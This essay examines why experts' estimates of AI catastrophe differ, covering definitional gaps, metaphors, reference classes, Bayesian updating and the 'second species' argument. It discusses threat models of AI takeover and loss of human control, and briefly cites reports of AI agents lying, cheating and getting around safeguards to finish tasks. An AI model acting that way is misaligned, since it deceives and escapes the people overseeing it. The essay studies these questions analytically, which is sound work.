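# How worldviews and deep metaphors shape disagreement over AI risk estimates

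## The estimates in dispute and what might explain the gap

For some years, people who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence have estimated the chance that it ends in disaster for humanity, a number usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term was mostly insiders' slang until September 2026. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems do what their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought it more than 10% likely that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026) quoted the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and objected that no data support the figure. About three weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.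 Both men are experts who have spent their working lives on the technology.

The table below puts their views beside others given or cited between May and November 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of them. Alex Turner, until recently a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his at a summit covered in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave his in a TIME essay summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke in Toronto, as recorded in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), and then in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The two group forecasts, both from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic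 Risk Forecasts* (2026), are the median of its standing panel of AI experts, LEAP, and the median of four leading AI models.

| Who | When | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | cited Sept 2026 | "doom", unspecified | none given | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Irving | Oct 2026 | superintelligent AI kills all humans | none given | about 50% | *Media Monitor* |
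| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover, if development runs as fast as possible | 3 years | about 50% | Wells |
| Alex Turner | Oct 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | one in three | EconoTimes |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | cited Sept 2026 | "catastrophic outcome" | none given | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | Aug 2026 | "doom", unspecified | none given | 10–20% | Scribner |
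| Evan Hubinger | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% | Shendruk |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Four AI models, median | Sept 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, median | May–June 2026 | much the same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
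| Yann LeCun | Oct 2026 | human extinction | none given | no number; "zero concerns" | Forlini |

Almost every row in the table estimates the answer to a different question. Some speakers also have little confidence in their own numbers. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is guessing wildly from gut feeling, and Irving explicitly claimed no precision.

### How much of the gap is verbal

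Scribner notes that people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, that civilization collapses, or that people live on in a world they no longer control. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it.

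The number depends a good deal on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Christiano published a breakdown of his own view, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out as a diagram. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in those ten years. Any of the four could be reported as his p(doom). *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list that puts him at 50% for human extinction through loss of control, well above any figure in the breakdown that fits that description.

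The meaning of Amodei's 25% estimate also varies between sources. In Scribner's article it is the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", and Amadori and colleagues add that it includes deliberate misuse of AI by people. The Forecasting Research Institute cites it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Deadlines change too. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. Some phrases are vague from the start. Another commentator on AI risk wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* which outcomes those would be.

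The LEAP panel's answers show how much wording alone can change an estimate, because the same people answered several versions of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. The median for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then was 2%, about thirty times lower. Moving the deadline for the larger catastrophe from 2030 to 2100 raised the median about seventeenfold.

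Estimates are higher still when the outcome is defined more loosely. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study in late 2025. As IDM describes in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, experts rated each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revised their ratings over three rounds. They put the probability of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. A large part of the gap between this figure and the LEAP panel's 0.3% by 2030 may be a disagreement about how many people have to die before harm counts as "catastrophic".

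Yet some of the gap remains even when the estimates are put in comparable terms. Christiano's 50% estimate assumes that development continues as fast as possible. LEAP's experts also assumed rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, but their median probability of a catastrophe by that year was 1%. Christiano's figure is for takeover and LEAP's is for mass death. In Christiano's 2023 numbers, however, most people died in roughly half of the takeover cases, so one could halve the 50% and compare 25% with 1%. This correction is crude, because the ratio is three years old and the deaths might come after the takeover, but careful wording alone would not remove a 25-fold difference.

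### Timelines, framings, metaphors and worldviews

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular level of ability. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from the LEAP panel, which used a strict definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. In spring 2026, the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Christiano told Patel in November that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence,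 a higher level than AGI, within a year.

A framing is a choice, often an unnoticed one, about what kind of thing AI is, and it determines which questions seem worth asking. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that until recently his main argument against the danger was that an AI would have to want to kill people, which would require it to have wants. That argument sounds nearly decisive to someone who regards an AI system as software, but someone who regards it as an agent will go straight to asking what it wants.

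A deep metaphor is a comparison that organizes a person's reasoning rather than merely decorating it. Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub, saying that you should worry unless you can be sure it will not turn on you (Fortune, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). Anyone who takes this comparison seriously has already accepted that AI will grow, that its present good behavior is poor evidence of how it will behave later, and that it will become more powerful than the people in charge of it.

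Worldview is the broadest of these terms, covering assumptions that reach beyond AI, such as how quickly the world changes or how much to trust a long theoretical argument. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that any AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Someone who believes societies generally react in time will probably believe it of pandemics and climate change too.

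### The rival explanations and what each predicts

One side may simply know less. Gowers says this was true of him, and that his old objections were what he calls layer-1 arguments, which come to mind first and have had well-known rejoinders for years. If ignorance were the main cause, long discussion should close the gap, mostly by changing the less informed side's estimates. A gap that remained after many hours of patient discussion among well-read people would be strong evidence against this explanation. It already fits poorly with the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun, since both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and neither can be short of technical knowledge. A weaker version of the explanation is that one side has missed recent news. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano explained his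 recent alarm partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. If missing this news were what divided people from him, they should come to share his alarm once they hear about the results.

The verbal explanation makes the clearest prediction, which is that the estimates should converge once the outcome and the deadline are fixed. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has long urged vague experts to specify both, though Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that "set a deadline and wait" is an unsatisfactory test when the event is everyone's death.

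People may also understand one another but expect different things to happen. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ mainly over how fast AI will progress and whether humans will keep control of it. Adherents of the "extinction" doctrine expect superintelligence soon and expect humanity to lose control of it. Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine also expect it soon but think its operators will keep control, so the first country or company to build it can dominate the rest. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect slower and more limited progress, in which AI takes over human tasks without changing the basic structure of economies and states.

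If such beliefs were the main cause, one could trace a disagreement to particular steps in an argument, and it should shrink when both sides assume the same thing about those steps. Each side should also be able to name, in advance, events that would change its mind. Forecasts from LEAP's experts partly test how much beliefs about pace matter. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a difference of about a factor of five. But someone who shared the panel's other beliefs and became certain of rapid progress would still estimate 10%, far below Irving's or Yampolskiy's estimate. Their higher estimates must come from their beliefs about control, or from something outside this explanation.

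Selection into jobs is a different kind of explanation because it can only sort people who already disagree. People who already fear AI may go to work on AI safety, while people who find the fear silly build products or do something else, so the gap appears to run between professions. If this is right, new recruits should arrive with the estimates typical of their team, and those who change their minds should tend to leave. If the work itself taught people to worry, they would arrive with ordinary views and become more worried over time. The evidence so far counts against a broad version of the selection explanation. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences in belief between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But those categories are so wide that a thirty-person safety team inside one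 laboratory could be entirely one-sided without noticeably affecting the results.

Strictly speaking, values should affect only what people do about a probability, but they can also influence the estimate itself. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and two people could agree on the 10% but disagree about whether it is tolerable. Gowers, however, admits that he avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared it would give him moral duties he didn't want, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's book on animal liberation. Loyalties and interests can affect estimates too. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of extinction. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reports that some people, apparently on the political right, then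 painted him as a Democratic operative. Marcus himself rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI does real harm. Benthall remarks that the warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares. If such influences mainly drove the estimates, the estimates should follow party, employer or circle of friends more closely than they follow knowledge. They should also shift when a group's leaders change their position, and people should give different numbers in public than they give in private or when they have money staked on being accurate.

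The remaining explanation is framing, the picture of AI a person starts with. If framing were the main cause, people could agree on the facts, and even on what the next few years will bring, and still disagree about the long-run outcome. They would also interpret the same event in opposite ways. One example is the hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by attackers using a language model or, by some accounts, by AI agents themselves. A person who pictures AI as a tool would see a security lapse, while a person who pictures it as a young animal would see an early sign of how it will behave when grown. Offering people a different comparison, with no new information, should also change their estimates.

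Framing is hard to separate from causal belief, because a picture of AI may affect a person's estimate by supplying causal beliefs or the probability from which they start reasoning. Seeing how people respond when an argument fails could help distinguish the two. Someone whose estimate rests on a particular causal step should lower it if that step is refuted, whereas someone whose estimate rests on a picture of AI will more likely keep the number and look for another argument to support it. It also matters whether the metaphor or the worry came first. Hinton may worry because he thinks of AI as a tiger cub, or he may have chosen that comparison to explain on television a worry he already had. A correlation between metaphors and estimates would not show which explanation is right.

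## How a metaphor can turn into a probability

To turn a comparison like Hinton's tiger cub into an estimate of 10% or 50%, a person has to draw conclusions about AI from it and then decide how much weight to give them. Linguists, planners and psychologists have studied how people draw such conclusions. Probability theory deals with the weighting, and it also helps to locate the points where two careful people can disagree.

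### Metaphor as reasoning

Lakoff and Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphor is mainly a feature of thought, though most people regard it as a device of style. They said people constantly understand "one kind of thing in terms of another". Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers talk of attacking a weak point, shooting down a claim or abandoning a position, and they act that way too, treating the other person as an opponent, planning a strategy and caring who wins. In a culture that pictured argument as a dance, people would aim for a balanced performance, and an outsider might not recognize it as arguing. A metaphor also has implications. Anyone who treats time as money has to treat it as limited, and therefore as valuable.

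The evidence in the book consists mostly of everyday phrases, and people can keep using a phrase without thinking of the idea behind it. An engineer who talks about "training" a model may not be picturing someone training a dog. Testing whether a change of metaphor changes anyone's judgment requires experiments, which psychologists have since run.

Schön (1993), in *Generative metaphor*, thought that metaphors help to "set the problems we later try to solve", usually without our noticing. He discusses one account of slum housing that treats the slum as a disease needing a cure, and another that treats it as a threatened natural community needing protection. The disease metaphor encourages medical remedies, including surgery (UIA, *Generative metaphor and policy-making*). Two planners could agree on every fact about a slum and still disagree about whether to demolish it. How people picture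 AI shapes the questions they ask about it in the same way.

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people draw conclusions from an analogy by carrying over relations between things from a familiar case, the base, to the case they want to understand, the target. They leave behind the attributes of the things themselves. People told that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over only some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because it is part of a connected system with attraction and orbit. Gentner called this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

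Once the parts line up, people take any part of the base's system that the target doesn't yet have and project it onto the target as a "candidate inference". Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that these inferences can be wrong, and that people need to check them against what they already know about the target. In the tiger case, people drop the stripes but carry over the causal chain from growth to strength to attack. The chain is persuasive because its links fit together in tigers, but the last link depends on a predator's instincts, and studying tigers can't tell us whether anything in an AI system plays the same part.

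People often choose comparisons by surface resemblance. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a situation that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film as an analogy when the situation also looked like it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts are better at recalling cases whose underlying relations match, at least in their own field. So a person who first met AI as a talking companion and one who first met it as a code library may have picked up different pictures of it for fairly shallow reasons.

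### Choosing what to count

The most familiar way to get from here to a probability is to count how often something happened in similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers in the same city. The set of similar cases is called the reference class. The frequency within it serves as a prior, a starting probability that a person can then adjust using further evidence.

Forecasters call this the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* refers to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes the original definition, in which the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and relies on statistics for a class of similar cases. The inside view works from details such as how the system operates, what its makers plan, and what could go wrong. Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for many other things,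 including deference to experts and a feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction, and that these habits benefit from the good reputation of counting cases. He describes analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because the sample can be tiny and the similarity loose. One of his examples is a person torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species.

Anyone who estimates a probability from the frequency of similar events faces the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data do not determine which class to use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. One could count a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a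 forced currency conversion. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who predict many individual cases at once, but cannot solve it for one case on its own.

Even within a single metaphor, the probability depends on which cases are counted. Suppose someone who thinks of AI as a technology counts a hundred major technologies, none of which killed everyone. A rule that goes back to Laplace adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This gives 1 in 102, or about 1%, for the next technology. If the same person counts a thousand inventions, the answer is about 0.1%. The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a human extinction. Someone who instead counts species that met a more capable competitor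 will start from a record with many extinctions.

### The same news, different estimates

Bayes' rule describes how a person should revise a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so that a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

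Two people might put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and 25%, the estimates that *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites for the "skeptics" and the "concerned" in an earlier study. If both accept a new finding and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, the first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. The second person's rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The table shows their estimates after further independent findings of the same strength.

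| Findings so far | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| One | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| Two | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| Three | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| Four | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

Both people responded to the evidence correctly and to exactly the same degree, so the ratio between their odds stays at about 333 in every row of the table. But the gap between their probabilities tripled after the first finding, and an onlooker would probably conclude that the evidence had polarized them. A study that measures only percentage points could therefore report growing disagreement where the two sides read the evidence in the same way. The gap becomes small only after the fourth finding, when the combined likelihood ratio is 10,000, so it can take strong evidence to overcome a difference in priors.

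The two people may well disagree on the likelihood ratio. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to complete a task. A person who pictures AI as an agent with its own aims may think such behavior far more probable in a world heading for catastrophe. A person who pictures AI as software will expect it to be faulty in any world, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. If the person at 0.1% uses a ratio of 1 and the person at 25% uses a ratio of 10, they end at 0.1% and 77%. The ratio between their odds grows from 333 to 3,330, so the same evidence has moved them further apart.

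Some disputes arise even earlier, over whether something counts as evidence at all. Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumors and a defendant's shifty manner, although either might carry some information, and scientists similarly require reproducibility and peer review. In Bayesian terms, excluding evidence means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever its real strength. Such rules delay conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took roughly eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus. How people picture AI can determine which rules of evidence seem reasonable to them. Those who see it as a product will normally ask for test results and a record of accidents. Those who see it as a rival species would find it absurd to wait for the accident record, so they have to rely more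 on theoretical arguments.

### Agreeing about everything except the picture

The next example is invented. Two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI turns out to resemble a new species and 0.5% if it turns out to resemble ordinary technology. To keep things simple, they treat these as the only possibilities. One gives the species picture a weight of 70% and the other gives it 2%. Each then averages the two risks according to those weights:

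0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 0.5% ≈ 21%

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1%

Their estimates differ by a factor of about nineteen, even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Research on how to control a species-like AI won't bring them much closer. If it led both to cut the 30% risk from such an AI to 15%, their estimates would fall to about 11% and 0.8%, still about thirteen times apart. Evidence about which picture is right would narrow the gap more. A finding ten times more probable under the species picture than under the other would raise the weights they give the species picture to about 96% and 17%, and their estimates to 29% and 5.5%, about a factor of five apart.

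It is not obvious what such a finding would look like, though, because "AI resembles a species" is too loose to be true or false. Using Gentner's account, we can make it more precise by spelling out the relations that the comparison carries over, for example that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and compete with people for resources, and then asking how probable it is that they hold. Much of the argument about the metaphor then becomes an argument about causes. Framing alone could explain only the disagreement that remains after the two people have spelled everything out.

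In this example, nobody's estimate can go above 30%, however firmly they believe in the species picture. People who give estimates of 50% or more must therefore think a species-like AI would be more dangerous than the example assumes, or hold a picture that the example leaves out.

### Why talking may not be enough

In theory, conversation alone should remove many disagreements. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

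He illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each then tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each makes several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one exchange may not bring them to agreement, but repeated exchanges will.

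The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's private information divides these into groups, and within every group that person's probability for the event is the same number, *q*₁. The probability across all the situations must then also be *q*₁. The same reasoning about the second person gives *q*₂. Because the two people share a prior, these are the same probability, so *q*₁ equals *q*₂. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough, and Aumann gives a small example in which each person knows the other's estimate but one stays at a half and the other at a third.

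Aumann had doubts about the assumption of equal priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued for it because people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observed that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily". This might count against Harsanyi, although each person may suspect the other of biased reasoning. Aumann added that attempts to reconcile people's probabilities, such as the Delphi method, make sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

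Different framings can break Aumann's assumption of a common prior even when people start with the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In his setup, the prior also includes how probable each possible piece of evidence would be in each possible world, so people who interpret an agent's cheating differently have different priors. Telling each other "0.1%" and "25%" will then do little, because each can attribute the other's number to a framing rather than to private knowledge. But some framings may rest on experience, such as twenty years of watching software projects run late, and these contain information that people can share.

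A disagreement that survives long discussion doesn't prove that the two sides have different priors. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2014) showed that Aumann's theorem needs assumptions he left unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each of them revises it by the standard rule. If either assumption fails, two people with the same prior can openly disagree. Someone who suspects that the other side dismisses sound arguments as "speculation" already doubts that the other side follows the rule.

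### Whether p(doom) is a meaningful number

The calculations so far assume that a figure such as 25% means something, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the published figures are too poorly supported to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases or by deducing it from a reliable model. Forecasters can combine the two methods for asteroid strikes, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and understand the physics well enough to estimate what size would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates for AI extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" because it has no suitable reference class and no comparable theory.

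A good track record would not justify them, they argue. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, one would need roughly a hundred million predictions under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy.

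This point is strong when the choice is between 1% and one in a million, but weaker when it is between 0.1% and 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor's approximation implies that a few hundred predictions, scored with the logarithmic rule, would expose a forecaster who never went below 25%. But a forecaster might exaggerate only about AI and be accurate about everything else, and Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument still applies to that case. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the record as a reason to believe it.

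Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can in principle give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind AI risk forecasts as an academic exercise. But they suspect that, with so little evidence to change anyone's mind, forecasts mostly reflect the priors people had when they entered the field, which is close to the framing explanation. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy, partly because they make it possible to hold forecasters to account. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. As one reader of their essay pointed out, it is hard to see how they know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

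Harford doubts that even an accurate forecast would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes, laptops or game consoles would supply it. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless for deciding what to build. He is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller AI disasters, since people can check those and may learn something about the larger ones. That would bring AI closer to the asteroid case, but only if a catastrophe is a larger version of a small disaster. People who expect AI to seize control think it is not, so they would find very little reassurance in a low number of small accidents.

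Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would keep the probability but add two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and only one of them has a star. Your Belief that you will roll a star is one in six, because you are certain of only one star. The Plausibility is four in six, because the three sides you haven't seen could also have stars. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

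In debates over AI risk, this can change what people seem to disagree about. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still report probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. The skeptics would be about 50% certain that no catastrophe will happen and would put the rest down to ignorance, while the concerned would put almost everything down to ignorance. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody has asked the two groups to separate their beliefs from their ignorance in this way, so this is only a possibility.

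This method has a reference class problem too. Lohn gets from Belief to probability by ignoring the unknown part, which assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead split the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get about 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned from the same answers. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts can produce strange and conflicting results. He also acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", though they at least keep people from hiding their ignorance in a single figure.

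Cotra is seriously worried about extinction and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk, but she has more sympathy for them than most people who share her worry do. She thinks that if governments relaxed the demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to adopt vaccine bans and other crank policies than careful AI regulation. In her view, science spares people from having to settle their priors because scientists look for "giant likelihood ratios" that overwhelm those priors, like the 10,000 in the table's last row.

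She fears this will take too long. METR, the AI evaluation group where she works, found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from later that year, the study design failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Even so, she thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could form in time, since fast progress also produces evidence fast. Much of that evidence so far concerns what AI can do, and a person who sees AI as ordinary technology can accept a great deal of it without raising a risk estimate of 0.1%. Only findings about controlling AI could produce giant likelihood ratios.

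## AI as a new species and training as evolution

Comparing AI to a species becomes an argument once someone says which facts about species should also hold for AI. Some writers point to what happened when one species became more intelligent than its neighbors. Others use natural selection to draw conclusions about what goals AI systems will have, how competition will change them and when they will match human abilities. A common argument that AI is fairly safe also draws on natural selection.

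### Intelligence and displacement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the best-known version of the species analogy the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize it in *The Selfish Machine?*, the human and gorilla lines split about ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. The novelist Samuel Butler had a similar worry in 1863, but he compared humans to domesticated animals rather than to a species people have endangered, predicting that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

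In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the second species argument and split it into four claims:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

The conclusion requires all four claims to be true, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance gets 66% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50% gets 6%. The gorilla example is evidence mainly for the fourth claim, so someone who finds it convincing still needs separate reasons to believe the other three.

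In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has warned about AI for two decades. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That implies a probability of extinction above 50%, but only if someone builds such AI. They also say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away. They base this timeline on recent progress in machine learning, since the history of gorillas can't help predict when AI will arrive.

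The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the first claim. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him objecting to the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart people up to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument depends only on this. He adds that mental abilities correlate with each other in people, in rats and across animal species. They also correlate across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would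 overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do this easily.

The record supports Alexander's view that AI will keep getting more capable. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss, but the need for them limits how fast an AI could learn about the world and doesn't set a ceiling at the human level.

Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance to collective intelligence. A person raised alone in a forest would have little advantage over a gorilla, so the relevant difference may be the ability to accumulate knowledge and coordinate. This could make AI more dangerous than the comparison between humans and gorillas suggests, because AI systems can copy themselves and share what they learn almost instantly. But it also means that a single brilliant system couldn't take control through intelligence alone.

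AI systems also depend on people in a way that early humans never depended on gorillas. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each side, Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. If they do, the safeguard no longer works. The fourth claim therefore depends partly on a forecast about institutions, which have no counterpart in the gorilla comparison.

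The choice of past cases also matters. The table lists the gorillas alongside other cases from Boudry and Friederich, from Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, and from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

| Past case | More intelligent side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | Humans | Gorillas survive, but their fate depends on humans |
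| Humans and livestock | Humans | Together they make up over 96% of mammal biomass, and humans control the breeding |
| Humans and bacteria | Humans | Bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics |
| Rabies virus and mammals | Mammals | The virus manipulates and exploits its hosts |
| Parasites and hosts | Usually the hosts | Parasites almost never kill off a host population |

The more intelligent side did not exterminate the other in any of these cases, and in the last three the less intelligent side does the harm. But writers picked these cases to make a point, and the list leaves out the dodo and the many other species that people have exterminated. Nobody has a neutral way to choose the cases, which is the reference class problem again.

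Even taken at face value, the gorilla case is better evidence for loss of control than for extinction. Gorillas still exist, but they no longer decide what happens to them. Someone reasoning from this case alone could, without contradiction, give a high probability to what Christiano calls "takeover" and a much lower one to everyone's death. In a 2023 study that brought together forecasters with low and high estimates of AI risk, some of those with high estimates started from a comparison like this.

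The comparison also leaves out that people build AI systems, test them and decide which ones to release, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. If builders can choose an AI system's goals, Ngo's third claim is false and the argument fails. People in the debate cite natural selection mainly as evidence that builders can't choose those goals.

### What people want and what natural selection favored

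Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare AI training to natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection preserved genes that helped their carriers leave descendants. It gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, which led to more descendants in the conditions of the time, but not a desire to spread their genes. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Anyone can now learn from a textbook what natural selection favored, but hardly anyone arranges their life around having as many surviving children as possible.

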